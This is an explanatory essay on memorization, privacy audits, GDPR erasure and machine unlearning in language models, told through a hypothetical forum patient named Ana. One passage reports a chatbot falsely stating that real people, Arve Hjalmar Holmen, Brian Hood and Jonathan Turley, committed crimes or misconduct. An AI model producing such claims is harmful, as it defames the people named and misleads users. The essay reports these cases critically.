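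Wei and colleagues did this on a larger scale and came close to measuring counterfactual memorization directly. They trained models in pairs at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion weights, with one model in each pair trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with insertions. The insertions included biographies of invented people, each with nine details such as a birthday and an identification number. They also chose at random whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data and did not make the models worse at ordinary tasks. When the inserted text appeared only early in training, models tended to forget it.

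Planted strings measure how strongly a training process retains a given kind of text repeated a given number of times. A developer that knows how often Ana's post occurs can use them to estimate the risk that the model retained it, but they can't show whether it did. Only the developer can plant the strings, and it has to do so before training, so Ana, a regulator or a court can hardly ask for them afterwards.

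### Membership inference

Membership inference tests only whether a given text was in the training data. Most tests work because models usually assign slightly higher probability to text they were trained on than to other text. Some sentences are predictable anyway, so the better tests compare the model with reference models whose training data the auditor knows.

A positive result can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a test catches 10 per cent of the people whose posts were in the training data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. An auditor runs it on 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the data. The test correctly flags 100 of them and misses 900. It also flags 99 of the other 99,000 people, so only about half of its positive results are right. If only 100 of the 100,000 had been in the data, it would correctly flag 10 people and wrongly flag about 100, so about one positive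 result in eleven would be right. Cooper and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because the false-alarm rate limits how often it flags text that wasn't in the training data, but not what share of its positive results are wrong.

For ordinary language models, catching 10 per cent of training examples at that false-alarm rate is optimistic. Researchers often score a test by the probability that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that even tests using many reference models score below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Luo and colleagues ran eight tests on passages containing email addresses and got scores between 0.5 and 0.6. *EL-MIA* (2025), which focuses on sensitive details, reports similar results for small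 models. Its best test on a model with 410 million weights caught 8 per cent of members at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, while guessing would have caught 5 per cent.

Training texts are easier to detect in other settings. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test that identified 2.6 per cent of the fine-tuning texts in one dataset, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports detection rates of 4 to 18 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, but for a less common kind of model that does not write from left to right.

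A text search of the developer's dataset would usually answer the question better. Membership inference becomes important when the developer has deleted the dataset or refuses to open it. It can also be used against Ana. If a company fine-tunes a model only on posts from the patients' forum, anyone who learns that her text was in the data learns that she is a patient.

### What an audit cannot show

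No audit of this kind can show that the model has not memorized something. Cooper and colleagues state that when a text fails to clear the baseline, the test supports no conclusion about it. Another wording, another language, more attempts or fine-tuning might still bring the text out. If the developer has added output suppression, the auditor may find only that the filter works. On removal, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that two models that give the same answers to a finite list of prompts may still differ elsewhere.

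Differential privacy can give a guarantee that testing cannot, but Nazare and colleagues note that it is costly and makes models less useful. The guarantee also usually applies to one record at a time, so it is weaker for Ana if her post appears forty times.

An audit of memorization also does not detect facts that the model infers. Makhlouf and colleagues had models guess personal attributes from 525 conversations between invented people, whom the models could not have memorized. On average, the models' first guess was right 87 per cent of the time for gender and 39 per cent for age. Staufer and Morehouse also cannot say how much of their result was inference. GPT-4o got about 50 per cent of the details right for people who thought their name revealed their background, and about 28 per cent for those who thought it did not.

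Audits use a baseline to remove such guesses, which is correct when measuring what the model memorized. But an employer who reads that Ana is probably ill cannot tell whether the model memorized this or guessed it, and may turn her down in either case.

### Tools for regulators

Few regulators could run such an audit alone, and the French data protection authority, CNIL, is trying to change this. Its *PANAME* page describes an 18-month project to build a software library for testing the privacy of AI models, with at least part of it open source. CNIL's partners are ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency; PEReN, the government's technical service for studying digital platforms; and a publicly funded research project on privacy. They say the project is needed because existing techniques require a lot of work before a company can use them on a real product, and because there is no common standard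 for coding the tests.

The project began in June 2025. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a March call for participants, invited organizations to try out the library, which will test whether someone can extract data from a model or re-identify the people in it. A shared library would make two companies' results easier to compare. Developers would still have to decide which patients to test, how many queries are realistic and where to find matched text, and bad choices can make a leaky model look safe.

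CNIL has also built Genmod, a tool that traces which published models derive from which others. CNIL released a faster version with an English interface in August 2026. If an audit found Ana's diagnosis in a published model, Genmod could help a regulator find the fine-tuned versions that may also contain it.

Independent tools also include an open-source library, listed on the OECD's *Privacy Meter* page, that runs inference tests and can support the impact assessments companies have to write under data protection law. Staufer and Morehouse published the code of their tool, which needs only a browser. It comes closest to something Ana could use herself, but she would have to enter her diagnosis to check for it.

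### Results that would satisfy each view

On the property view, Ana would have a complaint even if the model leaked nothing, because the developer used her post. If the dataset no longer exists, it would help her case if the model predicted her diagnosis well above the baseline, since a model can't memorize a post it never saw. A membership test would be a poor basis for billing the developer if half the posts it flagged were not in the training data.

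Under the control version of the dignity view, the most the developer could offer is evidence that the model gives the patient's diagnosis no higher probability than those of comparable patients it never saw, across many wordings and with a realistic number of queries. The developer would also have to tell her what the test could have missed. The reactions of Staufer and Morehouse's participants largely fit this view. They considered only 4 per cent of the answers a violation of their privacy, but 72 per cent of participants wanted to be able to have chatbots erase or correct what they generate about them.

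The limit version requires tests before release, and planted biographies suit those tests. Good results could clear a general chatbot but not the recruitment company's model, which would predict sick leave just as well even if it had memorized no one's personal data.

Under contextual integrity, the prompts that produce leaks matter more than the total number of leaks. If the model reveals the diagnosis only to someone who types in most of Ana's post, the information has hardly reached a new recipient. But if it reveals the diagnosis when an employer asks about her by name, the flow is wrong even if this happens rarely. The model should not give an employer a confident guess either, so the developer would also have to pass the tests of what models disclose to whom.

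## What an erasure request can reach

In late 2026 Ana decides that she no longer wants strangers to read about her illness. She writes to the forum, to Common Crawl, to the compiler of the dataset and to the company behind the chatbot, and asks each to erase what it holds about her. The answers will differ because these organizations hold different things. The forum has a post that a moderator can delete in seconds. The company has weights that may contain her diagnosis, and a chatbot that generates an answer about her only when somebody asks.

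### The right and its limits

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a controller to erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. The controller normally has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests, and cannot charge a fee.

| Ground for erasure | How it applies to Ana |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for their purpose | Plausible against the forum if the thread died years ago; weak against a developer that is still training models |
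| She withdraws her consent, and no other legal ground exists | Works against the forum if it relied on consent; the developer never had hers |
| She objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue | Her best argument against the developer |
| The controller is using the data unlawfully | Applies if the developer fails the balancing test or has no exception for health data |
| Another law obliges the controller to erase the data | Probably irrelevant |
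| An online service collected the data from a child | Applies only if Ana was a child in 2014 |

The third ground depends on the right to object in Article 21, which covers data that a controller uses on the basis of legitimate interests. Until someone objects, the developer can weigh its interests against those of millions of people in a single document, but if one woman objects to the use of her diagnosis, it must show compelling grounds for continuing to use it. Such grounds are hard to imagine, since the model would be just as good without her post.

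Article 17's exceptions let a controller keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, a duty under EU or national law, public health, or legal claims. It may also keep data for public archives, research or statistics if erasure would seriously impair that work. Technical difficulty is not an exception, so a developer that admits its weights contain Ana's diagnosis cannot refuse to erase it just because removing it is hard. This gives the developer a strong reason to argue that the weights contain no personal data at all.

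California's right to delete is narrower because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. A developer that took Ana's post from an archive did not collect it from her, and the state's exemption for public information would defeat her request anyway. California's Delete Act of 2023 created a state website where residents can send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. Ana would not have to write to 20 companies, but the act has the same exemption for public information, and a developer that does not sell personal data is not a broker.

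### The forum, the crawl and the training set

The forum should be the easiest place to erase Ana's data. Some forums respond to erasure requests by changing the username to "deleted user" and leaving the text. Ana wrote her name in the text, so the forum would have to edit or delete the post and look for replies that quote her. If her sister had written the post, the forum would have to weigh the sister's freedom of expression against Ana's request, and removing Ana's name and town might be a fair result.

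Because the forum made the post public, Article 17 also requires the forum to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that Ana wants their copies erased. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself when it visits a site, so the forum could find those visits in its server logs, but few small forums are likely to keep logs for 12 years.

In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against the Romanian company Russmedia about a post that had spread in this way. Someone had placed an advertisement on Russmedia's online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the marketplace was a controller for the advertisement, should have checked sensitive advertisements before publishing them, and had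 to take measures against copying. If courts extend this to patients' forums, Ana's forum would have duties at the only point where anyone could still stop the copying. But a forum is a less obvious case, because it does not earn money from each post as a marketplace does from advertisements.

Common Crawl is harder to reach. As an American nonprofit, it could argue that the GDPR does not apply to it because it neither offers services to people in the EU nor monitors their behaviour. If the GDPR does apply, Common Crawl could claim the research exception, since many researchers use its archive, but losing one post would hardly impair their work. The format of the archive is the practical obstacle. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that publishers' articles were still in the archive files after Common Crawl had told the publishers it was removing them. Common Crawl could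 compile a list of pages that users must delete from their copies, but it could not check whether they did.

The training set is ordinary text, so the developer can search it for Ana's name and town. The developer has to find every copy, and different crawls may have collected dozens. Article 19 of the GDPR also requires controllers, including the compiler of a public dataset, to pass erasure requests on to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A compiler that lets anyone download the dataset without registering does not know who received it.

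A deleted post can also come back when the developer next downloads the 2014 crawl. To prevent this, the developer needs a record of what it deleted. A list of names would be as sensitive as an opt-out register, so the developer could store only a hash of each post, a short code calculated from the text that can't easily be turned back into it. But a hash matches only identical text, so it would miss a copy with a different line break or a quotation in someone's reply.

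### Whether the weights contain personal data

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a discussion paper arguing, as developers had hoped, that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relationships between them into numbers. Ana's surname might become three fragments, none of which refers to her. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they can lead to a particular person, and the commissioner thought tokens lack this function. The commissioner acknowledged that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but considered such attacks too laborious to count as a reasonable means of identifying people.

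On this view, an erasure request can't apply to the model itself. It can still apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, because the operator processes personal data whenever the chatbot produces an answer about someone. So even on the reading most favorable to developers, Ana would have a claim against the chatbot's answers.

The argument from fragments would also imply that a compressed medical record is not personal data, since its pieces mean nothing individually, but it clearly is. The commissioner's argument about the effort of extraction is stronger, though it depends on the model. Extracting a post that occurs once in the training data is usually impractical, but details that occur dozens of times can be extracted fairly often.

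Five months later, in December 2024, the EDPB issued an opinion that adopted a test based on effort. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is "insignificant" how likely someone is to extract their data from the model and how likely a query is to produce it, even by accident. The EDPB reasons that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The developer has to supply the evidence, and regulators should assume that most models need a thorough evaluation.

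What counts as insignificant depends on factors such as how unusual a record is, who can use the model, and how much time and money an attacker would need. Few people in Ana's town have her illness, so her record is unusual and the risk to her is harder to call insignificant. The EDPB also distinguishes a model that only a company's employees can use from a published one, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods. It considers direct access to the model as well as access through a chatbot, so a filter on the chatbot's answers cannot by itself make the weights anonymous.

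The EDPB gives no figure, and one would be hard to choose. Suppose 50 people a year ask the chatbot about Ana, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing her diagnosis. Her diagnosis would leak about once in 200 years, which seems insignificant. If the model poses the same risk to a million people, it will leak about 5,000 diagnoses a year. The EDPB's wording suggests a test based on the risk to each person, so this model might pass. A regulator concerned about the whole population would probably not accept it.

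The Court of Justice has not ruled on model weights. Its closest judgment is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025, which companies have cited to support a narrower idea of personal data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and Deloitte did not have the key. The Court held that a person's opinions are personal data about that person, but that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. That depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people. The Board had the key, so it still had to tell people that their comments would go to Deloitte.

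If the same reasoning applies to weights, they could be personal data for one company and not for another. The developer, which has the training set, can feed the model the opening of Ana's post and see whether it continues with the diagnosis. A small firm that runs the downloaded model to sort invoices has no such text and no reason to try. The analogy is imperfect because Deloitte could read every comment but did not know who wrote it, whereas with a language model the difficulty is extracting the information, which comes with Ana's name. *EDPS v SRB* therefore supports looking at each holder separately, but gives little guidance on how hard extraction must be before the weights stop counting as personal data.

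Under California's statute, personal information can exist in an AI system that is "capable of outputting" it, so a small likelihood of output would be enough. This could help a Californian who tells a chatbot about an illness in a private conversation that the company later uses for training. The right to delete applies because the information came from the consumer and is not public, and the company cannot refuse simply by saying that models cannot hold information. The statute does not specify how a business should delete anything from a model's weights.

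### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

In November 2025, courts in two countries decided within a week of each other whether a model can contain a copy of a work it was trained on. They were applying copyright law, but the question resembles the one about Ana's diagnosis.

The Munich case concerned lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA, which collects their royalties, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one when the chatbot delivered the lyrics to a user. The court found the first even though the lyrics existed in the model only as probability values spread over many parameters. The law firm CMS explains that the model only had to be able to produce something recognizable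 as the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the tokens in the lyrics often had probabilities close to 100 per cent.

OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court found that the exception covers copying works to build a training set but not keeping them in the trained model, because memorized lyrics no longer serve any analysis. OpenAI also argued that rightsholders who put their works publicly online had implicitly consented to this use, but the court still largely upheld GEMA's claims. A developer would probably say that Ana had implicitly consented too, but with less justification, because a patient asking for advice is even less likely than a songwriter to expect commercial use.

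A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about the training, which it could not show had happened in the United Kingdom, but still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an intangible thing such as a model can in principle be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and never had, so it was not a copy of them.

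The London judgment resembles the Hamburg paper, and the Munich judgment resembles the EDPB's opinion, but the courts also had different evidence. GEMA could show the model outputting the lyrics, whereas the London judge found that the model in her case held no photographs. The two courts might therefore have agreed about a model that had memorized Ana's post, or about one that had learned from it and retained nothing recognizable. They differ most on what counts as a copy. The London court required the weights to store the work, while for the Munich court it was enough that a simple prompt could recover it.

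Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich court mistook incidental memorization for copying and stretched reproduction beyond its purpose. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a legal commentary, finds parts of the court's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing. Wyczik's objection has some force in copyright law, which protects the expression of a work and requires something that counts as a copy. It has much less force in data protection law, which covers any information about a person, in any form. If the chatbot can tell an employer that Ana is ill, it does not matter whether anything in the weights resembles her post.

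Neither judgment was final. OpenAI announced an appeal, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, another law firm's commentary, calls it surprising that the Munich court did not refer the case to the Court of Justice. That court's first case on generative AI concerns answers taken from live web pages, which do not depend on what the weights contain. Pliauškaitė (2026), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, reports that in November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, concluded in a non-binding opinion that chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they use online articles to answer questions in real time.

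### How companies handle requests

Developers mostly treat erasure requests as requests to change a chatbot's answers. OpenAI has a form for asking it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, but the form asks for the prompts that produced the data, so Ana must first find such a prompt. When artists asked Meta in 2023 to delete their data from its AI training, the company replied that it could not process the requests without evidence that its AI had produced their personal information. Such requirements put the burden of proof on people like Ana, who cannot see what employers ask the chatbot.

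The resulting filter can be crude. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had reported a bribery scandal and whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted for it. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The block protected both men from further false stories, but it also stopped ChatGPT from writing anything else about them or about anyone with the same name. Ana might not mind disappearing from a chatbot, but a self-employed translator with the same name might lose customers.

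In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person, which would affect everything else ChatGPT could say about them.

The next complaint from noyb, to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it said that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the false claims, but noyb argued that they might still be in the model. It asked the authority to order OpenAI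 to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing such results.

Erasure fits this case badly, because there was probably nothing to erase. No web page had reported the murders, so deleting documents from the training set would not have helped, and the weights may have held no more than his home town, some facts about his family and a general pattern for crime reports. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have them corrected, and those rules fit a false story better. GEMA's lawsuit included a similar complaint, that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to songwriters. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed this part of the claim, which rested on the songwriters' general personality rights. A songwriter credited with altered lyrics has suffered less than a man whom a chatbot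 calls a murderer, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how a court would treat Holmen or Ana.

Erasure also goes wrong in companies that do not train models. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities, coordinated by the EDPB, checked how organizations handle erasure requests. In joint findings published in early 2026, they reported missing internal procedures, poor information for people making requests, trouble deleting data from backups, and weak anonymization in place of deletion. The anonymization problem resembles the dispute about model weights. A company that replaces a customer's name with a number and keeps the rest of her record claims that what remains is no longer about her. A developer that deletes Ana's post and keeps the model makes the same claim, and in both cases somebody has to test whether it is true.

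A court can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep much of what it had already saved.

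The logs may include an employer's question about Ana and the chatbot's answer, even if she has never used ChatGPT. If she asked OpenAI to erase that exchange, it could not rely on the exception for legal duties, which covers only duties under EU or member state law. It might rely on the exception for legal claims, although her diagnosis is irrelevant to a newspaper's copyright claim.

### Remove it, or keep it out of the answers

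The Council's October 2026 position on the Digital Omnibus would add a version of this practice to the GDPR for leftover special-category data. A company that cannot delete the data would have to keep them out of the model's outputs and, as Cornelißen notes, away from third parties.

An earlier draft shows how governments expected the rule to work. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, sets out these steps:

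1. The developer takes technical and organizational measures to avoid collecting special-category data.
2. If it nevertheless identifies such data in its datasets or its model, it erases them.
3. If erasure is impossible or would take "manifestly disproportionate effort", it protects the data without undue delay, so that they do not contribute to outputs or reach third parties.
4. It regularly checks whether its measures work, and documents the results.

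The draft's preamble gives re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort. It also bars a company from using the exception for health data that people type into the chatbot, or for a purpose that requires health data. The exception would therefore not cover the recruitment company's model for predicting sick leave.

The developer can find Ana's post in the training set with a text search, so the rule would probably require it to delete the post. For the weights, the developer would argue that retraining a large model to remove 300 tokens is disproportionate, and a regulator would probably agree, unless cheaper methods of removal turn out to work. In practice, the choice between removing and suppressing would then mean deleting the post from the files and putting a filter on the model.

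The duty in the second step begins when the developer identifies the data. No developer will find every patient in billions of pages, but a request that gives Ana's name and the thread's address identifies the data for it. The developer could not then claim ignorance. The rule would most help people who know where their data are, and would do little for people like Ana's sister, whose illness someone else may have mentioned online.

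It is less clear how the rule would fit with the right to erasure. The new provision would be an exception to the ban on using special-category data, and Article 17 would still contain no exception for technical difficulty. A developer could argue that leftover data protected by a filter are lawful, so Ana cannot demand their erasure as unlawful data. But she could still object under Article 21, a right that the Council's position expressly keeps. If the developer had no compelling reason to refuse, it would have to erase the diagnosis, which would bring back the problem the filter was meant to avoid. Developers will ask courts to resolve this by treating an effective filter as a form of erasure, and courts might agree.

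Some governments disliked an exception for one industry. In comments to the Council of the EU in March 2026, Latvia warned that a derogation limited to a single technology risked undermining the GDPR's technological neutrality. A hospital that cannot delete a record from an old database, for example, is not allowed to hide it instead. Supporters can reply that the hospital can buy a better database, while the developer cannot buy a model that stores each person's data separately in its weights. The reply is weaker for a developer that could have excluded patients' forums before training. The May draft allows for this by making the precautions a condition of the exception.

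### Whether a filter would satisfy the three theories

On the property view, an output filter would not satisfy Ana's request, because the model would still hold her data without her permission. The Munich court's reasoning supports this. It treated the memorized lyrics in the model as an infringement separate from the chatbot's answers, so a filter on the answers would have left the first infringement in place. Härting concludes that there are good arguments for requiring AI companies to take out licences if they cannot rule out memorization. Ana could accept a licence that included the filter as one of its terms, but the filter would not replace payment.

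Under the control version of the dignity view, a filter is also not a final answer while someone can still extract the diagnosis. An engineer might switch the filter off during an update, and a customer with direct access to the model might never have had the filter. A filter could be acceptable for a limited time. Ana gets what she asked for, only later, if the developer deletes the post from its training data now, blocks answers about her illness in the meantime and retires the old weights when the next model is ready. Most developers replace their models often enough to make this promise, but they cannot recall an old model they have published.

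An effective filter could satisfy the limit version for a general chatbot, and in one respect it does better than deletion. If the company blocks every statement about a private person's health, it also blocks guesses and inventions, such as the story about Holmen, which had no source to delete. To do this, the filter has to recognize what kind of statement an answer contains, which a list of names like the one that stopped ChatGPT from discussing Brian Hood cannot do.

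Contextual integrity comes closest to accepting the Council's compromise, provided that the developer keeps the weights to itself. But a crude filter would also block appropriate flows, such as sharing the translator's business address. The filter would also have to apply wherever the employer is. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require a search engine to remove links from its results worldwide, and a developer might apply that ruling to chatbots and filter answers only for users in the EU. An employer in Zurich or New York could still ask about Ana, although the norms of a patients' forum apply equally to that employer.

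## Whether unlearning can take a person's data out of a model

A filter can stop the chatbot from telling an employer that Ana is ill, but anything the model has retained about her stays in its weights. If she insists on having her diagnosis removed from the model itself, the developer has to alter billions of numbers without knowing which ones her post affected. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced this problem, *machine unlearning*, in 2015. Researchers have since proposed many methods, a few supported by mathematical proofs and most only by test results.

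### The model that never saw the post

According to *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026), Cao and Yang counted a removal as successful if the altered model had the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on the remaining data.

The comparison is between distributions because two training runs never produce quite the same model, even on identical data. *Exact unlearning* therefore requires a method to produce any given model with the same probability as retraining without Ana's post. The finished weights could have come from either process, so an auditor can't confirm exact unlearning by inspecting them and has to check what the developer did.

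A relaxed version, *certified removal*, comes from *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). It guarantees that nobody can reliably tell the altered model from one that never saw the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, write the condition as two inequalities:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

U is the model after unlearning, and R is a model retrained without the data. S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would name Ana's illness when asked about her. Pr[U ∈ S] and Pr[R ∈ S] are the probabilities that the unlearned model and the retrained model are in that set. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter guarantee. δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance for rare cases in which that limit does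 not hold. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities must be equal, which is exact unlearning.

Suppose a model retrained without Ana's post would have a 1 per cent probability of naming her illness by guessing. If ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, the probability for the unlearned model must lie between about 0.90 and 1.11 per cent. The lower limit is useful too, because a model that suggested every illness except one when asked about Ana would also reveal hers.

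The 2019 method works for linear classifiers, simple models that add up weighted features to reach a decision. Training one has a single best solution, so a developer can estimate how that solution would change if one example were removed, and add random noise to hide the remaining error. Training a language model has no single best solution. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, call such certificates impractical for language models, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that most of the theory still covers only small, well-behaved models. The developer therefore cannot offer Ana a certificate for its chatbot.

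### Retraining one part of the system

Retraining from scratch without Ana's post meets the exact standard by definition. If the developer is about to train a new model anyway, dropping her post from the dataset first adds almost no expense. Replacing the current model early is expensive. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that thousands of people might ask for their data to be removed, and that a developer could at least combine their requests into one training run.

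In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer divides the dataset into *shards* and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. When a user asks a question, every model responds and the system combines the responses, for instance by averaging the probabilities they give to each next token. If Ana's post occurs only once, it has influenced only one of these models, so the developer deletes the post and retrains that model. The developer can save more time by training on each shard in slices and storing the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last version stored before the model saw the post.

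With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining 5 per cent of the system, if training time grows in proportion to the data. Handling 20 requests one at a time would take as much computation as training the whole system once. The developer has a month to answer, so it can batch them. If the requests fall in random shards, the chance that a given shard is unaffected by all 20 is (19/20)^20, or about 36 per cent. The batch would therefore require retraining about 64 per cent of the system, or 13 of the 20 shards. A batch of 100 requests would require retraining more than 99 per cent, so the developer might as well retrain everything once a month. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests to several shards among SISA's limitations.

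Using more shards reduces the amount of retraining. With 1,000 shards, 20 requests would affect only 2 per cent of the system, but each model would learn from a thousandth of the data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs transfer learning on complex ones, which means each model starts from one already trained on other data. Writing about any subject is a complex task. If 2,000 pages discuss Ana's rare illness, each of 20 models would see about 100 of them. Starting from an existing language model would help, but retraining would not remove the influence of Ana's post if that existing model had trained on a web crawl containing it.

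*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that SISA made deletion about ten times faster than full retraining in tests on deep networks, mostly with image classification and tables of data. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) consider SISA rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training pipeline and much more storage. They also report that it can make language models less fair, although later adjustments can reduce the bias. The developer also has to choose the shards before training, so they cannot add SISA to a model that has already trained on Ana's post.

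Her post is also probably in more than one shard. If the dataset contains 40 copies from different crawls and the developer distributes them at random, they will end up in about 17 of the 20 shards. Sorting pages by web address would put every copy of the thread in the same shard, but a blog that quoted her, or something her sister wrote elsewhere, could still end up in a different one. Sorting by person would keep more of this material together, but the developer would first have to work out which of its billions of pages are about Ana, and do the same for everybody else.

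### What a perfect retraining leaves behind

Exact unlearning removes only the data on a list, the *forget set*, which somebody has to draw up. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs covers family pictures, or pictures in which the person stands in the background. In Ana's case, a reply that quotes her diagnosis clearly belongs on the list. Her sister's account of caring for "my sister" might belong there too if readers can tell that she means Ana.

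A model can retain the effect of forgotten text when similar text remains in its training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, built datasets with several near-copies of each item, using paraphrased questions and answers for language models. When they removed one version with common unlearning methods, the language models could often still answer the question. Even retraining image models from scratch left traces of the removed picture, because its near-copies were still in the data.

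They conclude that most methods fail the definition of unlearning because they remove the sample but not all of its influence. This definition is too strict for Ana's developer in one respect. What the model learned from other patients who described the same symptoms comes from their posts, even if it overlaps with what it learned from hers, so she has no claim to its removal. But the finding is a good reason to search for quotations and paraphrases of her post as well as exact copies. The retrained model could still guess her illness from other clues, as Viljoen's argument predicts.

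Deleting a person's data can itself reveal information about them and about others. Suppose the forum publishes the age of its oldest member, 81, and that member asks to be erased. If the forum correctly updates the figure to 78, readers learn the ages of both the departed member and the next-oldest, who asked for nothing. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* describes both risks for trained models. It explains that the retraining standard determines what a system should output, whereas privacy depends on what those outputs reveal. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise finds no straightforward link between deletion and privacy. If the developer published its weights before and after removing only Ana's post, comparing the two versions might help an expert work out what was removed. Processing many requests together would make this harder.

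### Pushing a text out of a trained model

Most work on unlearning in language models uses *approximate unlearning*, which changes the weights of the finished model. The simplest method is *gradient ascent*, or training in reverse, which adjusts the weights to make Ana's post less probable.

The method's weakness is that it has no natural stopping point. It works by raising the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Cutting that probability from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the loss by about 4.6, and cutting it again to 0.001 per cent raises it by another 4.6. The second cut counts as much as the first, even though the model would already almost never produce the text. If the method runs for too long, the model loses the ability to write coherently, so developers usually add a second objective that rewards the model for still predicting other text well.

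*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a fix, known as NPO. Other training methods show a model pairs of answers, one better than the other. NPO uses only the bad answers, in this case the text to forget, and minimizes this loss:

L = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability the model currently gives to a text in the forget set, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β (beta) is a positive number the developer chooses. The average runs over the whole forget set. If β is 1, the method starts by pushing as hard as gradient ascent. The push falls to 18 per cent of that strength when the text is ten times less probable than it was originally, and to 2 per cent when it is a hundred times less probable. The loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this limit with making the process more stable.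 As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

Neither method aims to match the probability that a retrained model would give. Suppose the original model, given the start of a patient's post, names the illness 90 per cent of the time. If NPO makes this a hundred times less likely, the figure falls to 0.9 per cent. That might be about right for Ana's rare illness. But for a patient with the forum's most common illness, a retrained model might name it 30 per cent of the time, so the unlearned model would name it suspiciously rarely.

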